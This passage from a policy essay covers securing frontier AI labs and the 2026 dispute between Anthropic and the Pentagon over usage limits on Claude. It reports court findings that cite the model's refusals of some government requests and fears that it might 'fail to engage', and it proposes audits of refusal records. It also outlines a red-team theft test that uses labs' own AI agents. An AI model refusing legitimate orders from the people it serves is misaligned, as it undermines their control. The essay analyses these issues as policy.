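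Arnold calls the spending a "strategic co-investment" by the government, and his tiers would spare most companies. His point about timing holds even if the claims of widespread theft are wrong, because secure data centres take years to build and models improve every few months. If officials wait until a model is clearly worth a billion-dollar espionage operation, the lab won't have a secure data centre to put it in.

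### What vetting can and cannot do

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help labs check their staff. The government could extend full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, which would limit those jobs to US citizens. It could investigate people for specific risks, such as ties to a foreign intelligence service, and let the lab decide what to do with the result. These investigations could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. Or a lab could submit names for a simple check against security databases. Chemical plants used to do this, and the checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

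Each of these would catch some people that an ordinary check of criminal records and past jobs would miss, but none would reliably catch someone who turns to spying later. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began copying files in 2022. He pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Closer monitoring of what he copied would probably have helped more than a deeper investigation when he joined.

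Citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty too. Theodore Hall, a New York-born physicist at Los Alamos during the Second World War, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

The United States has also lost scientists by suspecting them of disloyalty. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on American military projects during the Second World War. The government revoked his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, kept him under watch for five years and then sent him to China, where he led the country's missile programme. More recently, the Justice Department's China Initiative brought weak cases against several academics, including Gang Chen of MIT. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month, conceding that it had created a perception of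 bias.

Investigators can also flag an innocent person because a database is wrong or out of date. If a lab then quietly takes that person off a project, they may never learn why. Mitch and colleagues call for clear rules on who qualifies and how agencies store the information. A right to see and challenge the finding would also help, though officials would resist this where it could expose a source.

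Strict security rules would burden small companies most. Google already handles classified information and can spread the cost of guards, secure rooms and security officers across a huge business, but a start-up with 60 employees can't. Tiered rules based on a model's abilities would reduce the problem, but a small lab that made a breakthrough would suddenly face the full cost.

### A lab with 500 researchers

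Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and the government requires its 500 core researchers to hold Top Secret clearances. If 70 percent of those researchers were born abroad, as in the Georgetown study of top researchers, the requirement would apply to 350 foreign-born people.

Nobody publishes how many of the labs' foreign-born staff have become citizens. About half of all immigrants in the United States have become citizens, but AI researchers tend to have arrived more recently. If the share is between 20 and 50 percent, another 70 to 175 people can apply.

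| | If 20 percent have become citizens | If 50 percent have |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 150 | 150 |
| Foreign-born citizens | 70 | 175 |
| Eligible to apply | 220 | 325 |
| Not eligible | 280 | 175 |

The lab would lose between 35 and 56 percent of its core researchers from this work even if investigators approved every application. Those who could apply would wait about eight months, roughly the average for a Top Secret clearance in early 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then had a backlog of more than 200,000 cases. Five labs of this size would add fewer than 2,000 applications, which would barely lengthen the queue, and officials could process those applications first.

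Which work stops during the wait for clearance depends on how officials apply the rule. If nobody may work with the weights until the clearance arrives, the lab can't train its next model, adjust the current one or study how it works internally. Its researchers could still prepare data, write code and experiment on small models. At the pace Rosen and Covino estimate, the performance of a rival's models would double twice during the wait. If eligible researchers may keep working while investigators check them, work on the weights can continue, but the lab still loses the 175 to 280 researchers who can't apply.

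A narrower rule would disrupt research much less. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to copy its weights. Suppose only 50 people have direct access to the weights, and everyone else works through software that runs their experiments and returns the results. The lab could fill those 50 positions from the 220 to 325 eligible staff, and foreign researchers could continue most of their work. This fits RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. The rule would give less protection to training methods, which all 500 researchers would still need to know. The lab could divide its research into compartments, as the Manhattan Project did, but people who can't discuss each other's work make slower progress.

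### The national laboratories as secure hosts

The government could offer the AI labs space at sites that already have guards, cleared staff and isolated networks, instead of turning private offices into military sites. Gekker and colleagues call the Department of Energy's laboratories natural starting points because they have protected nuclear secrets and materials for decades. The department's laboratories also separate open science from classified work, so foreign scientists can take part in the open science.

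CSIS sees benefits for both sides. AI companies are running short of high-quality training data, and the national laboratories have decades of scientific records and can generate new data by simulating processes such as nuclear reactions and the ageing of materials. Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million in 2025 to work with industry on AI models for science. In return, the government can use frontier models for its own missions. Researchers at Sandia are developing AI tools to detect threats to nuclear command systems, and Livermore uses advanced computing to track the spread of weapons.

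CSIS also warns that these partnerships give attackers more ways in. The most secret networks have no connection to the internet, but much of the work on data and models takes place on less protected systems around them. The administration's planned American Science Cloud would share laboratory data with universities and companies, and a hacker could attack the partner with the weakest security. CSIS recommends strictly vetting who may join and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

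If Chinese hackers stole a commercial model from a system that also supported nuclear work, US officials might think they were preparing to attack the nuclear arsenal and respond far more forcefully than they would to theft. CSIS argues that this prospect could deter some thieves. It could also start a crisis over ordinary industrial espionage, which is a good reason to keep commercial AI work and nuclear systems on separate machines.

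A more basic obstacle is that the national laboratories can run a finished model but don't have the computers to train the next one. El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, uses about 30 megawatts. Harris and Harris think a secure national project would need a data centre of around a gigawatt, more than 30 times as much. The government could build one on Department of Energy land, but the AI lab's staff and methods would still need protection, and the parts would come from the same foreign suppliers.

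Hosting at a national laboratory therefore makes most sense for a few especially dangerous jobs, such as training a model on secret weapons data or testing one without its safeguards. It cannot protect the copies a private lab keeps on commercial servers for customers.

### How to test the labs' defences

A realistic attempt at theft would provide better evidence than more interviews. Each lab could store a dummy file the same size as its real weights and protect it the same way. A government team would then have a year to steal the file using hacking, planted insiders and the lab's own AI agents, with the resources RAND assumes an attacker has at SL4. Officials could publish whether the team succeeded and how long the lab took to notice, but keep the details secret.

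If several labs stopped the team using their own money and government warnings, voluntary help would look sufficient against that level of attack. If the team stole the file by exploiting weaknesses that the labs knew about and had not paid to fix, there would be a good case for binding standards. If labs that met strict standards still lost the file, Washington would have reason to consider moving the most dangerous work to government sites. A successful theft would be stronger evidence than a failed attempt, because a real adversary might be more skilled or more patient than the team.

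The FBI and the NSA could give Congress a classified list of every confirmed theft of model weights or training methods, and publish the totals. That would show whether the disputed claims of regular theft are right, at least for thefts that someone detected.

The dispute over vetting needs a separate trial. A few labs could introduce the tailored checks for the small group with access to weights, then record how many people left, how many checks wrongly flagged someone, and how long projects were halted. Anthropic could also publish how the export directive affected its research in June, when its foreign staff were kept from using Mythos 5 for two weeks.

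The government team should also try to steal a dummy file from a national laboratory. People who want to move frontier AI to national laboratories assume it would be safer there, but nobody has compared them with private labs under the same attack.

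## Who decides how the state uses the models?

Even if a lab could keep its weights from every foreign state, it would still have to agree with its own government on how the government may use the model. A missile manufacturer rarely faces this problem because a missile has one basic use. The same copy of Claude, Anthropic's main model, can translate an intercepted message, plan a supply route or sort through the records of millions of Americans. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited some of these uses, and in 2026 the two sides disputed the limits in public and then in two courts.

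### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

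Anthropic had no practical way to enforce these limits. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model after delivering it. If an officer broke the terms, the company would probably never find out.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring similar wording in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two main ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

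The two men traded drafts for three months. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The company was offering some flexibility, but Michael described the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

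Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Talks continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

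The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic prohibited. If that is true, the fight was mainly over who should decide how the Pentagon uses the models.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's designation relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

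| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Which court heard the case? | The federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
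| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Congress wrote Section 3252 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the threat to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but only after finding in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

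Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She reasoned that an adversary works in secret, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government had first warned that the company might shut Claude down during an operation, but then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

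The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the second law, FASCSA, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) FASCSA covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this phrase covers only hostile conduct because it ends a list of hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that a person can manipulate a product without bad intent, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

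The majority relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

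Neither incident is strong evidence of that danger. According to Lin's order, the health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model before using it. Still, testing can't cover every situation, and a commander could reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses orders. The two courts disagree less about Anthropic's intentions than their different rulings suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that the company had no bad motive.

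Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed FASCSA at threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling forces a contractor to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it meant. Their objection is persuasive because every lab shapes its model through training. If training counts as manipulation, the definition excludes almost nobody, and the only real limit is whether a court finds the secretary's fears reasonable.

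### The position in December 2026

Only one of the two designations is in force; the other is void. Lin's injunction prevents most of the agencies in her case from carrying out Trump's ban, so civilian departments can use Claude. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

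Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

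That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that the company's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". That list is much broader than the two limits in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces the interview, also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

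### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. The parts it published allow all lawful purposes and say that the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards instead of handing over a copy.

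xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems in February without publicly insisting on limits of its own. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose. Its contract is said to state that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful operations.

The surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract is fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. The weapons clause is weaker, because it forbids only what the government's rules already forbid. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

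OpenAI may nevertheless have more practical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs its own filters in its own cloud can block a request, whereas Anthropic could do nothing once it had delivered Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit's worry about a model that fails at a critical moment would therefore apply to OpenAI too. This suggests that the Pentagon objected less to technical restrictions than to a supplier claiming the right to refuse requests.

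### Why elected officials should decide

The government holds that people who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use a lawful weapon. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for an operation, and a court-martial can punish an officer who breaks the law of war, but citizens cannot vote Amodei out. Hegseth told him that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

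Military operations also depend on many suppliers. If the makers of the satellites, the radios and the targeting software each reserved the right to reject a mission, a commander would need several companies' permission to act. Some decisions leave no time to ask, and a contract that required an officer to call an AI lab first would be unworkable in those cases. Ships, for example, already carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor could not react quickly enough.

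In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lawfare also concedes that Claude raises some real vendor reliability problems, but questions the steps Hegseth took.

This is a strong case for buying from another supplier, which Lin's order allows the Pentagon to do, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic. The government argues that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the military. Lin answered that existing rules already restrict subcontractors, and that Michael never raised this concern in his memo justifying the designation.

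Much also depends on the word "lawful", because the executive branch usually decides in secret what the law allows. For years government lawyers believed that the Patriot Act let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that it did not, but the court could rule only because Edward Snowden had leaked the programme two years earlier.

### Why a supplier may refuse

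Anthropic holds that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, just as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge for trucks it cannot carry. Its argument on weapons rests mainly on technical knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. The people who trained a model are well placed to know how it fails, although the armed forces know more about the conditions in which they would use it.

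The surveillance limit depends on a different argument, that the law has fallen behind. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a person's location history, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. This used to matter less because people had to read the records. If an agency bought the location records of a million Americans, one analyst spending ten minutes on each file would need about 83 years of full-time work. A thousand copies of a model, each taking a minute per file, would finish in about 17 hours. They could list everyone in the data who visited a mosque, a gun shop or a protest, and the agency might not break any law.

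Anthropic's refusal does not stop the agency from doing this with another company's model. Anthropic also has no democratic mandate to fill gaps in surveillance law. It could drop the limit next year to win a large contract, and the public would have no say in that decision either. Anthropic's right to refuse is easier to defend than the claim that its refusal protects Americans.

### Why Congress should write the rules

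If the executive cannot be trusted to interpret its own powers and a company has no mandate, Congress is the obvious body to set the limits. Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, has argued that Congress should do so. Legislation would bind every lab and every agency, so the Pentagon could not avoid a rule by changing suppliers.

Congress could start from two bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced one in March 2026 that would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorization and for mass surveillance of Americans. It will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first. The House passed the other in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

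A law against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would be hard to draft. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover the guns that protect ships from missiles, so the law would need to distinguish defence against incoming weapons from attacks on people. It would also need a threshold for "mass surveillance", perhaps by requiring a court order before an agency uses AI to combine records on more than a set number of Americans it does not suspect of anything. Presidents often claim that Congress cannot direct military operations, and Trump could veto the bill. But Congress has regulated surveillance and weapons before, and the Pentagon says it does not want to use AI in the ways the law would forbid.

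### The president's memorandum

NSPM-11, Trump's national security memorandum on AI, addresses both parts of the dispute: unlawful surveillance and agencies' dependence on vendors that restrict how the government uses their models.

A rule against unlawful surveillance does not resolve the main disagreement, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that current law may permit. Reducing dependence on one vendor is sensible, because an agency with several suppliers can switch when one refuses a task and has no need to threaten it. But if agencies did this by refusing every vendor's restrictions, they would lose some warnings about what a model cannot safely do.

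The officials whom the memorandum governs would do most of the enforcing. Presidential memoranda bind agencies because the president can dismiss people who ignore them, and citizens and companies generally cannot sue over a breach. Inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, could investigate, but both have lost independence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and three of the board's members, which left the board without a quorum. A later president could also change or revoke the memorandum without asking Congress.

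### Candour after the designation

Voluntary cooperation depends on labs telling officials about their models' weaknesses. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives labs a reason to be careful about what they disclose, because the court treated Claude's past refusals as evidence of a security risk. A lab that warns the Pentagon that its model may refuse a task or perform it badly could be giving the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

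Public warnings carry a similar risk. The Michael memo counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. In November the America First Policy Institute defended the designation by citing the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned of a chilling effect on professional debate.

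So far there is little evidence that Anthropic has become less open. A month after the designation, it briefed officials on Mythos Preview before releasing it to anyone, and in the June settlement it promised more access and information. But Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and told the court that the designation threatened several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. A start-up that earned most of its income from defence work could not survive a loss on that scale, so it would be more likely to stay quiet. Its silence might go unnoticed, because there would be no record of the warnings it chose not to give.

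According to Lawfare, government officials fear that Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into its models. Punishing a company for limits it disclosed makes this problem worse, because it gives labs a reason to hide theirs.

### Is a company's veto a safeguard?

A company veto becomes harder to justify in a democracy the more it protects the public. A veto by one lab protects very little while other labs are willing to replace that lab, as OpenAI did on the day of the break. If every frontier lab refused the same use, the veto would be effective, but about five companies would then be setting defence policy. They might also break antitrust law if they had agreed to refuse.

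A lab's refusal can still be useful as a warning. Anthropic lost a contract over its refusal, which brought the question of AI surveillance to Congress and the courts. A single state-led project would remove both this warning and the private veto, adding to the concentration of power that worries its critics. Public shareholding would not replace the warning, because the government would be both the customer and a part-owner.

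A negotiated contract could let the lab warn against a use without giving it a veto. The contract would list the prohibited uses and require the lab to disclose every restriction it had trained into the model. The Pentagon would test the model and report refusals, and neither side could change the terms during an operation. If they disagreed about an urgent defensive use, the military would go ahead and an outside reviewer with security clearance would examine the decision within a few days. A surveillance programme takes weeks to set up, so the reviewer could rule before it began. If the relationship still failed, the Pentagon would end the contract after an agreed transition and could not call the company a security risk without evidence of sabotage. Anthropic had already offered to help with such a transition.

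Binding rules on the labs would not by themselves govern how the state uses the models, since both the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act leave military use to governments. If Congress required labs to train dangerous abilities out of their models, it would also have to bar the Pentagon from treating this training as "manipulation".

Courts are better at checking a penalty than at checking how an agency uses a model. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had excluded it, so it could sue. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, which makes it hard for them to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. In the Anthropic cases, two courts examined the company's conduct in detail, but neither had to decide whether any particular use of Claude was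 lawful.

Inspectors could fill part of that gap. Claude Gov already records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see. An inspector with a security clearance who did not report to the Pentagon could use the scores to find suspicious requests, read them and tell the intelligence committees in Congress what the agency had done. The inspector could also use the records to check how often the model had refused a legitimate order.

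### What would settle it

A ruling by the full appeals court, or later by the Supreme Court, could decide whether an openly stated contract limit makes a company a supply chain risk, but it would not settle what the military may do with a model that has no such limit.

A year of inspected records would provide better evidence on that question. If inspectors found that agencies never used AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk, writing Anthropic's surveillance limit into law would barely constrain the Pentagon. If agencies did it often under powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, Congress would have to decide whether to allow it. Frequent refusals of urgent and lawful orders would support the Pentagon's fear that suppliers are unreliable, while very few would suggest that it had exaggerated the danger.

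The weapons limit needs a different test. Independent testers could run several labs' models and trained human operators through the same simulated attacks involving civilians, false signals and lost communications, and compare how often each chose the wrong target. If the models did much worse, Anthropic's objection would be correct for now, regardless of who had the right to make it. If they did as well as people, the objection based on reliability would no longer hold, but Congress would still have to decide whether a machine should be allowed to kill without a person's approval.
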